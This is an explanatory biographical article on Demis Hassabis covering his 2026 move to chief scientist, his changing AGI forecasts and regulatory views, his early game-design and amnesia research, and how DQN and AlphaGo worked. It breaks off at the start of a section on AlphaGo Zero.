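# Demis Hassabis's career: games, neuroscience, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

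## Hassabis's position, public forecasts and early career in games

Demis Hassabis, born in London in 1976, is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and entrepreneur. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he ran it for sixteen years. Since August 2026 he has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and advises the British government on AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and received a knighthood the same year. Before DeepMind he was a strong junior chess player, a game designer and then a neuroscientist.

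Much of DeepMind's work relies on neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which developers tune using examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error with a score for success. From the start, Hassabis has aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He now expects it before the end of the decade and thinks it could be dangerous. Many AI executives hold similar views, but Hassabis has a longer and more varied record than most, so there is more to check his views against.

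### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Nobody replaced him in that post, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis wrote to staff that he had worked towards AGI all his life, that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand", and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" (Gruber, 2026). In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis had "been spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and that the two had long discussed a role that would let him concentrate on the future of AGI.

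*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next of Google's flagship AI models, had missed three release deadlines. In one week in June, the company had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his exit on the same day as Hassabis's move. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, and another could not recall ever seeing him in the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

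Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reported a gentler version from two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said that nobody pushed him out, that the handover had been in the making for at least a year, and that he had struggled to enjoy being a technology executive rather than a scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the change to late models. It also quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every. Shipper thought Hassabis cared more about long-term research, such as world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave), than about the coding skills Google needed to compete.

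These accounts are broadly consistent, though anonymous sources cannot establish how much the delays hastened the move. Google's lag was also short. Less than three months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Gemini 4 model first in its index ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026), and Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 when Hassabis stepped back. The episode is better evidence about his appetite for running a product business than about his scientific judgement. Because of the move, he now makes his forecasts one step removed from the daily work of building models, although Pichai's post, reproduced in ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), promised that he would stay closely connected to the teams.

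### Forecasts of AGI

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and strong scores on narrow tests do not count. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 must derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026, Hassabis still saw large gaps. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" and that memory also needed work.

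His dated forecasts run as follows, with the years they imply.

- 2010: DeepMind set out on "a 20-year mission", in the words of the interviewer in *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*. That points to 2030.
- May 2023: "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Fortune (2023) quoted him. That points to 2033 or earlier.
- About 2025: "maybe 50% chance" in the next five to ten years, so 2030 to 2035. In the same interview he called DeepMind "pretty much dead on track".
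- Early 2026: five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. That gives 2031 to 2036, or later.
- April 2026: a very good chance within five years, so by 2031, according to the Chinese news site The Paper, in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).
- May 2026: 2030, "plus or minus a year", in a talk at Stanford whose transcript McDowell (2026) published in June. (The automatic transcription prints the year as "20, 30".)
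- October 2026: two to three years, so 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Wall Street Journal, in a profile that Kanchwala reported.

For fifteen years the central date in Hassabis's forecasts stayed close to 2030. Then, within about ten months of 2026, the latest date in his range moved from 2036 to 2029. Kanchwala points out that news outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures, so the exact changes are uncertain, but the forecast clearly moved earlier. Hassabis gave a reason at Stanford that outsiders can at least examine. He said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had become useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had expected later had arrived together.

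None of the AGI dates has fallen due. The only forecast old enough to score is a vaguer one from the May 2023 appearance, when Hassabis also expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" and saw no reason for progress to slow. Both parts held up. He was less good on the route. He told the Stanford audience that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the neural network design behind chatbots, worked for language. That surprise was expensive. DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. (Scaling laws are the regular improvements that language models show as developers add data and computing power.)

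Outside forecasters expect a much longer wait than Hassabis does. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate prediction) answered 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, when Hassabis was naming a year around 2030, close to two decades earlier. The two milestones differ, but a system that could do everything a human mind can, including rediscovering general relativity, would presumably come close to passing the panel's test as well.

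Some of his other statements are harder to score. In June 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported his claim that AGI would let humans start to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". In May 2026 Hassabis closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that the line was deliberate (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*). By "singularity" he means the era around the arrival of AGI. He often adds that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He gave the Stanford audience no way to measure either factor of ten, and the phrase is best read as a call to prepare.

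### Risk, regulation and commercial interest

In 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. He does not support a pause in AI development, because he thinks it would be very hard to enforce worldwide and that the likely gains for health and the climate justify carrying on. He has instead asked for urgent research into tests of how capable and controllable new models are.

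In his Stanford talk, Hassabis said restraint is so difficult because the leading labs are in a prisoners' dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all the labs took their time, but a lab that releases early gains an advantage, so each has a reason to hurry. He said that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. That might have delayed AGI by ten years and produced specialised tools for science and medicine along the way. The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know* counts the CERN idea among a series of failed attempts to govern AI.

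He now wants regulation that can change quickly and that draws on what the leading labs are seeing. The newsletter *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026) mentions his proposal for a self-regulating body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". About a week earlier, in Dublin, he had reportedly warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. Kanchwala sees a tension between these two remarks. The Stanford talk makes them easier to reconcile, because in it he called for urgent government involvement but argued that any fixed rule would be out of date within two years. His position is weaker on who would direct the regulation, since a regulator that relies on the labs for information leaves them a good deal of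 influence, and Hassabis holds senior posts at the company that owns one of them.

Hassabis has a commercial interest in how people see AI. Alphabet sells Gemini, and its shares fell about 4% on the day he changed jobs, according to Albergotti. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Investors will pay more for an AI company if they believe AGI is near. Hassabis is aware of this problem, and at Stanford he suggested that some of his peers' messaging might have "ulterior motives", such as raising money. In his favour, he gave later dates for AGI than his rivals did for years. When an interviewer told him in 2025 that others were saying two or three years, he stuck to five to ten. That defence no longer applies, because by October 2026 he was also saying two to three years.

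Google has also dropped at least one earlier safety commitment under commercial pressure. In the 2025 interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, TIME asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to pursue his life's goal, because Google had dropped an old pledge and was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. His warnings about AI may well be sincere, but he has not always been able to make Google act on them.

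### Chess, Theme Park and Black & White

The fullest account of Hassabis's early life is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that Penguin Press published in March 2026. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That much access can make a biographer sympathetic, and a review on the Popular Science Books blog, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), calls Mallaby "a huge Demis Hassabis fan", though it also praises the book as a solid history.

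Hassabis learned chess at four by watching his father play his uncle. In January 1990, aged 13, he reached an Elo rating of 2300, which remains his peak. This was exceptional for his age, though still far below the professional elite, and he captained many of England's junior teams. Elo ratings are calculated from a player's results, and someone rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. At 2300 Hassabis could expect about 76% of the points against an opponent rated 2100, and about 9% against a grandmaster rated 2700. Biographies often say that he reached "master standard", but his formal title is Candidate Master, the lowest of the four open titles awarded by the international chess federation.

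Hassabis credits chess with teaching him to break ambitious plans into manageable steps. Nobody else can verify that chess taught him this, but his later projects show that he did it well.

Hassabis finished school at 16, and Cambridge asked him to wait a year because of his age. He entered a magazine competition for a job at Bullfrog Productions, the studio of the game designer Peter Molyneux, and began there by testing other people's games. At 17 he was co-designer and lead programmer, with Molyneux, of *Theme Park* (1994), in which the player lays out rides and food stalls, sets prices and hires staff. The program uses simple rules to update a few numbers for each visitor, such as hunger, thirst, money and mood. These numbers, rather than a script, determine whether visitors queue, buy things or go home. If the player puts more salt on the chips, for example, visitors get thirstier and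 the drinks stall sells more. This was simulation rather than machine learning, because the visitors don't learn. The game was a serious piece of engineering for a teenager, and it sold several million copies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. He went to Cambridge, where he took a double first in computer science in 1997.

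After Cambridge, Hassabis joined Lionhead Studios, Molyneux's new company, and biographies describe him as lead AI programmer on its game *Black & White* (2001). The player is a god with a giant pet creature that learns how to behave from strokes and slaps, which resembles the reinforcement learning DeepMind later worked on. Hassabis left Lionhead in 1998, three years before the game's release, so he probably led the AI work at an early stage. Richard Evans designed and implemented the AI in the released game, won several awards for it, and later became a researcher at DeepMind.

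### Elixir Studios

Hassabis left Lionhead to found Elixir Studios in London with David Silver, a friend from Cambridge who would later lead DeepMind's work on the game of Go. The company signed publishing deals with Eidos, Vivendi Universal and Microsoft. Its first project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was planned as a political game that simulated an entire fictional country.

*Theme Park* had needed only a few numbers for each visitor. The plan for *Republic* included hundreds of characters, each with a distinct personality, as well as a nation's politics. If every character can have a relationship with every other, 100 characters make 4,950 pairs and 500 make 124,750. A home computer of the time had to keep track of them while also drawing the streets.

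*Republic* could not be built as planned. *Book Review*, an essay on the Millicosm newsletter, retells the story from Mallaby's book. The press named *Republic* the most anticipated game in the world, and the delays mounted. Silver lost nights of sleep getting enough of the game ready for demonstrations, which the team still had to run on souped-up machines with several processors. *Book Review* accuses Google DeepMind of overpromising and fiddling with demonstrations again in later years under Hassabis, and faults Mallaby for refusing to make the connection.

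The game released in 2003 was much smaller than planned. It scored 62 out of 100 on Metacritic, a site that averages critics' reviews. Elixir's second game, *Evil Genius*, a spoof of spy films, was far less ambitious and scored 75. Both games received BAFTA nominations for their music. In April 2005 Elixir sold its rights to various publishers and closed.

Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) traces the company's downfall to the gap between what Hassabis could conceive and what computers could run, and argues that he has been learning to manage that gap ever since. His own remarks partly support this. At Stanford he said that games had taught him how to run companies and large engineering projects. He also recalled an early crisis at DeepMind, when a program could not win a single point at a simple video game and the money was running out. His previous company had attempted a game that the hardware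 could not run, and he now feared that "maybe we are still 10 years too early".

*Republic* is the closest thing in Hassabis's early career to a test of his forecasting. He made a public promise that depended on computing power, and although the idea was good, he overestimated what the computers of the day could do. An AGI date is partly the same kind of promise. The comparison has limits, since he was in his twenties and ambitious games often run late. *Republic* also had to run on computers that customers already owned, whereas an AI lab can buy more computing power if it has the money. After the closure, Hassabis went back to university to study memory.

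## Amnesia, imagination and the founding of DeepMind

The hippocampus is a small curved structure deep in each side of the brain. People need it to form episodic memories, which are memories of events. Remembering a particular lunch in Paris is episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is general knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from people who have lost the hippocampus. The most famous, a man known as HM, had surgery for epilepsy in 1953 that removed much of it on both sides. He could still hold a conversation, but he could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

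Hassabis started a PhD at University College London (UCL) in 2005, the year Elixir Studios closed. He studied the neural mechanisms behind imagination and memory, according to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. He has often said that he went into neuroscience to find ideas for AI, because the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. His supervisor was Eleanor Maguire. According to Frith's *Maguire, Eleanor, 1970-2025* (2025), her most famous work showed that part of the hippocampus grew in London taxi drivers as they learned the city's streets. The hippocampus therefore seemed to matter for both remembering events and navigating, and it wasn't obvious why.

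### The 2007 experiment

Episodic memory is hard to study because everyone's memories are different and an examiner usually can't check them. Hassabis and his colleagues asked patients to imagine things instead, since everyone can try to imagine the same beach. There were already hints that amnesia affects more than memory of the past. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, the patient HM answered "whatever is beneficial". But *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that nobody had systematically tested imagination in patients whose damage was confined to the hippocampus.

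Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men aged 24 to 70. Brain inflammation had damaged both of each man's hippocampi, but scans showed no damage to neighbouring areas. Ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ served as controls, two for each patient. An examiner read each participant ten short cues. Seven described ordinary settings (a beach, museum, pub, port, market, forest and castle), and three asked for something that might happen to him, such as an event the next weekend. He was asked to describe each scene in as much detail as possible without using a real memory, with a printed card to remind him of the cue. The examiner could ask for more detail but could not suggest anything new.

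The main score was the experiential index, which ran from 0 to 60. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, explain its four parts:

- Content: the number of spatial references, things present, sensory details, and thoughts, emotions or actions, with a maximum of seven points for each.
- The participant's own ratings, from 1 to 5, of how far he felt he was there and how clearly he could see the scene.
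- The spatial coherence index. The participant ticked whichever of twelve statements fitted his experience. Eight described a joined-up scene ("I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye") and earned a point each, while four described fragments and cost a point each. The researchers then shifted the total to run from −6 to +6.
- The scorer's judgement, from 0 to 10, of how vivid a picture the description produced.

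The P value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Measure | Patients | Controls | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential index | 27.54 | 45.06 | 0.002 |
| Spatial coherence index | 0.10 | 3.68 | 0.007 |
| Spatial references | 2.38 | 5.28 | 0.002 |
| Scorer's quality rating | 3.88 | 7.13 | 0.004 |
| Participant's sense of presence | 3.46 | 3.65 | 0.65 |

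The gap on the main index is more than four times the controls' standard deviation of 4.02. The patients could name things that belong on a beach or in a museum, but the things they named did not form a coherent place. Mullally and Maguire quote one patient who compared the experience to listening to the radio when he should have been watching television.

The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations. Patients found the task no harder than controls did (2.20 against 2.13 on a five-point scale). They also did not repeat themselves, as they might have if they kept forgetting what they had just said. To test whether the patients simply couldn't think of suitable objects, the team gave one randomly chosen patient photographs, sounds and smells to work with. He did no better, but a result from one patient is weak evidence.

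The main scorer knew which participants were patients, and a second, blind scorer checked only two participants. This matters less for the spatial coherence index, which was based on statements the participants ticked themselves. But the index relies on amnesic patients reporting accurately on what they had just imagined, and the same patients rated their sense of presence about as high as the controls did.

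One patient, P01, had no trouble with the task and scored near the top of the controls' range, so the other four must have averaged only about 22 out of 60. The result holds with or without him, but the paper's title says flatly that such patients "cannot imagine new experiences", and one of the five could. Maguire's remark in Scientific American's *Amnesiacs Not Only Forget the Past, They Cannot Imagine the Future* that they "really are stuck in the present" was also too strong.

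### Scene construction theory and its critics

Hassabis and Maguire proposed an explanation called scene construction in *Deconstructing episodic memory with construction* (2007). In this theory, the hippocampus helps to build and maintain a spatially coherent scene in the mind, using details stored elsewhere in the brain. Remembering a party, imagining a holiday and planning a route all need such a scene, so damage to the hippocampus harms all three. Other brain regions supply the sense of self and of time. The journal *Science* counted this line of research among its ten breakthroughs of 2007.

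The theory had several rivals. One held that the common process is self-projection, in which people mentally move themselves to another time. This does not easily explain why the patients did as badly on cues like the beach, which involve no particular time, as on cues about their own future. A second theory, constructive episodic simulation, holds that people imagine the future by recombining details of past episodes. On that view, the patients failed because they had lost those details. Hassabis and colleagues admitted that they could not entirely exclude this, but they had chosen commonplace settings that general knowledge should be enough to fill. P01's case also supports their position, since he could still imagine scenes despite having almost no reliable memories of his own life. Mullally and Maguire add that recombining memories does not explain why such patients get lost.

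The older, standard view conflicted most directly with Hassabis's findings. On this view, the hippocampus is needed only until the outer layer of the brain has taken over a memory. If so, patients with hippocampal damage should be able to imagine a beach from what they learned before their illness. In 2010, Larry Squire, a leading defender of this view, and his colleagues tested it by asking such patients to recall past events and imagine future ones. They found that the patients' ability to imagine the future was intact.

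Maguire and Hassabis replied in 2011 that Squire's patients were barely amnesic. Mullally and Maguire wrote that the patients were not amnesic at all and that their memory deficits were mild and statistically insignificant. Squire, McDuff and Frascino answered in the same issue of the journal with *Reply to Maguire and Hassabis* (2011), and the two sides did not agree.

Studies of patients alone can't easily settle whether imagination depends on the hippocampus, because each side can explain away the other's cases. Patients who can imagine may have a hippocampus that still works a little, and those who can't may have damage elsewhere that the scan missed. Hassabis and colleagues conceded that no scan can show for certain which tissue is working. Mullally and Maguire report that the original finding held up in seven further patients and that other research groups have found similar deficits.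 The first result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, but the doubt about hidden damage remains.

A different experiment on the seven patients is more persuasive. People tend to remember a close-up photograph as showing more of the background than it did, apparently because they extend the scene in their minds without noticing. When they see the same photograph again, they often think the camera has moved closer. The patients made this mistake less often than controls and more often recognized that the two pictures were identical. A weakened ability to construct scenes can explain why the patients remembered the pictures better than healthy people did, but poor memory cannot.

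### Patients who can still imagine

P01, who had lost nearly half the volume of each hippocampus, was a problem for the theory, so Maguire's group looked for someone like him. Jon, born 14 weeks early, had also lost about half of each hippocampus and had developmental amnesia, in which the damage dates from birth or early childhood. He scored 42.80 on the experiential index and 3.10 on spatial coherence, close to the control averages. P03, a patient of similar age and IQ whose damage came in adulthood, scored 20.30 and −1.30. In 2010 Maguire and colleagues suggested that the remaining hippocampal tissue supported the performance of both P01 and Jon.

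A later scan supported this for P01. In 2012 the group reported that what remained of his right hippocampus became more active when he imagined scenes than when he imagined single objects. Perhaps he had kept enough of it to construct a scene but not enough to form or retrieve memories.

The guess was wrong for Jon. Mullally, Vargha-Khadem and Maguire (2014), in *Scene construction in developmental amnesia*, scanned him while he imagined scenes and found no extra hippocampal activity. They concluded that he was using another method, probably one based on general knowledge. Jon had already described something similar in 2010, which makes this explanation look less like an attempt to rescue the theory after the fact. He said he had to start somewhere and fill in the details, a skill he had worked on for years, whereas P01 said that a scene came to him "in one shot".

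Other people with developmental amnesia can do the task too, including a group of 21 schoolchildren with moderate memory problems or amnesia and the patient described in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* (Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem, 2011). The 2007 test measures descriptions, and people can produce a good description in more than one way, so a good score does not show that someone is picturing a scene in the usual way.

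Researchers still use the theory, though they now attribute less to the hippocampus. In *From single scenes to extended scenarios* (2026), Taube, Leelaarporn and colleagues scanned 19 people who imagined objects ("a black espresso"), scenes ("a busy café") or events that unfold over time ("meeting a friend for coffee"). The hippocampus contributed mainly to scenes and events. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, was most active for events, and Taube and colleagues think it starts the process and links one scene to the next.

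In *Mental Scene and Memory Construction and the Hippocampus*, Rolls (2026) gives a detailed computational account of how the brain might construct scenes. In his theory, an area next to the hippocampus holds the map of the scene, and the hippocampus recalls it by sending signals back to that area. *Missing images*, a 2025 review, applies the idea of scene construction to people who cannot form mental pictures.

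Evidence against the theory also remains. A study that Squire co-wrote in 2013 found that patients with hippocampal damage could do standard imagery tasks, such as mentally rotating a shape. In *Shaping the Space*, Blomkvist (2025) replies that people can solve such tasks without forming an image, although nobody checked how those patients solved them.

Nearly twenty years later, the 2007 finding is well supported for most adults with severe hippocampal amnesia, and the theory is a serious contender, though it has needed some revision. Hassabis's personal contribution is easier to see here than in the rest of the work that made his name, because he was the first of four authors on a paper about the subject of his doctorate.

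### The founding and sale of DeepMind

After his PhD, Hassabis held a joint fellowship at UCL, MIT and Harvard. At UCL he worked in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which studies the mathematics of learning in brains and machines. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander whose 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, covered how to define and measure machine intelligence. Both wanted to build AGI when most academics thought the goal was disreputable or hopeless. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked on social policy and conflict resolution.

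The founders usually described their mission as two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. This was an unusual business plan because it included no product and no date for one. Early backers included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press estimates of the price ranged from $400 million to about $650 million. The founders reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never said who sat on the board, and the ban did not last. The sale gave Hassabis the computing power that Elixir had lacked.

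### DQN and experience replay

In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers published a program that learned to play seven video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A fuller version, the deep Q-network or DQN, appeared in Nature in February 2015. Hassabis and his colleagues have said that his neuroscience helped with DQN, which makes it the best test of whether his neuroscience helped his AI.

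DQN saw only the pixels on the screen and the score. Its neural network estimated a number, Q(s, a), for each action a that was possible in a situation s. This number stands for the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the program compared its estimate with a better-informed one:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

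Here r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ was 0.99. Training adjusted the network to shrink the gap between the two estimates. The program sometimes pressed buttons at random to discover moves it had not tried.

Methods like this were already decades old, but they tended to go wrong with large neural networks. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order trains on many similar examples in a row and may overwrite what it learned earlier. Experience replay helps by letting the network learn from stored experiences in random order. DQN stored its most recent million experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and drew 32 at random for every update, mixing old and new. It also calculated the target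 from an older copy of the network, so that the target did not shift at every step.

The Nature paper tested both fixes separately. On *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, DQN scored about 317 with both fixes and about 10 without replay. DQN used the same design and settings for all 49 games, but a new network was trained for each. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to do many things in the right order before earning any points.

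Replay was essential to DQN, and it resembles a process in the brain. When a rat rests or sleeps after exploring, cells in its hippocampus fire in rapid sequences, in the same order as on the journey, as *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (2025) describes. In 2017 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick discussed the parallel in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the journal Neuron. Kumaran had worked on both the amnesia study and the Nature paper. The review compares DQN's store of experiences to a very primitive hippocampus. It presents replay as a direct product of the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly, then trains the slower outer layer of the brain by playing experiences back.

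The dates don't fit that account well. Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, described experience replay in a 1992 article and a 1993 thesis on robot learning. He wanted learning programs to stop throwing away experience that had been hard to collect. Hints of replay in rats had appeared since 1989, but the best-known early recordings were published in 1994 and the theory that the review cites in 1995. DeepMind's researchers did not get the method from neuroscience, though neuroscience may well have given them confidence in it or a reason to try it again.

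In his own research, Hassabis had argued that people rebuild a scene each time they remember it, using the same process as imagination. DQN instead stores exact records, replays them unchanged and does not generate new scenes. DeepMind came closer to scene construction in 2018 with a network that was given a few views of a simple room and generated an image of it from a new angle. Hassabis was the last-named author of that paper and of the Nature paper on DQN, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. He was not an author of the original 2013 Atari paper, whose first two authors were Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from Hassabis in 2026.

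Hassabis's main contribution to DQN was the company behind it. He had helped choose the goal, hired people who could pursue it and raised the money to support them through the early period when their program could not win a point. DQN could react to a screen but could not plan ahead. For AlphaGo, its next famous program, DeepMind took the planning method from earlier game-playing software rather than from the hippocampus.

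## AlphaGo: how it worked and what it showed

Go is a Chinese board game about 2,500 years old. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that Go had been "the Mount Everest of game AI".

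IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs of that kind use tree search, exploring possible continuations and comparing where they lead. No computer can search to the end of a chess game, so the program stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a formula. Strong human players helped to write the formula, which weighs factors such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

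Go was harder for computers than chess mainly because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. All stones are alike, and whether a group is safe can depend on stones on the far side of the board. Go also has far more possible games. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess. Even the chess sequences are too many to search exhaustively, so size alone doesn't explain why Go was harder.

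By the early 2010s, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search to get partly around this problem. The program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, rather than scoring it with a formula. It counts the wins and spends more time on the moves that have done well. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level. DeepMind kept the search and used neural networks to make it far more selective.

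### The networks and the search

Silver, Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo's design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (*Nature*, 2016). They started with a policy network, which gives every legal move in a position a probability, and trained it to predict the moves people would play. The data came from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. These games supplied 29.4 million positions, of which a million were kept aside for testing. The best version predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44.4%.

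In matches, AlphaGo used a faster network that scored 55.4%. The version that scored 57.0% averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it slow. Without search, the slower network beat the match network in 69% of games, but inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because it took more than ten times as long to process each position.

Next, the team copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play, meaning games against versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After a day and about 1.3 million games, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

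The third part, the value network, takes the place of the missing formula. It takes a position and predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The first attempt had a problem similar to DQN's trouble with near-identical screens. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and training on these made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

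AlphaGo's search joins these parts by repeating four steps thousands of times per move:

1. Start from the current position and follow the most promising moves down the tree until reaching its edge.
2. Add a new position there, and use the policy network to give each possible move a probability.
3. Evaluate the position by averaging two numbers: the value network's prediction, and the result of one very fast game played out to the end.
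4. Carry the evaluation back up the tree and update the average for every move along the path.

In the first step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation so far of the positions that the move led to. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves available in that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

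Suppose that c is 1 and there have been 31 visits in total. Move A has a Q of 0.52, a P of 0.40 and 30 visits, so it scores 0.52 + 0.40 × 5.57/31, or about 0.59. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.10 and one visit, so it scores 0.50 + 0.10 × 5.57/2, or about 0.78. The search tries B, even though A has the better average and the policy network thinks it four times as likely. If B then turns out badly, its Q falls, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. (It used a c of 5 against Fan Hui, so it explored more than this example suggests.)

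The search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated human players, than with the copy trained further by self-play, even though the copy was stronger. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo therefore still used a network based on human play to choose which moves to explore, while self-play influenced how it evaluated the resulting positions.

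The paper also measured how much each part added to the program's strength. On one machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without the fast games, and to 1,517 with only the policy network and no search.

### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. The two also played five faster, informal games, and Fan won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

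Fan was well below the world elite. Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 international titles, and he expected to beat AlphaGo in a landslide when they met in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had improved the program since October, with larger networks and a value network trained on AlphaGo's own games. AlphaGo won 4–1.

Two moves from that match became famous. In game two, AlphaGo played move 37, which most professionals would not have considered and some commentators first took for a mistake. In game four, Lee played an unexpected move 78 when commentators thought he was losing. AlphaGo replied badly while still putting its chance of winning at about 70%. A few moves later that estimate fell sharply, and AlphaGo played a run of poor moves and lost. A commentator suggested soon afterwards that the search had discarded the line Lee chose, which is a likely reason for the error. The search gives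 few visits to a move with a very small P, so it can miss a strong reply.

In May 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so the close score does not mean that Ke nearly won.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

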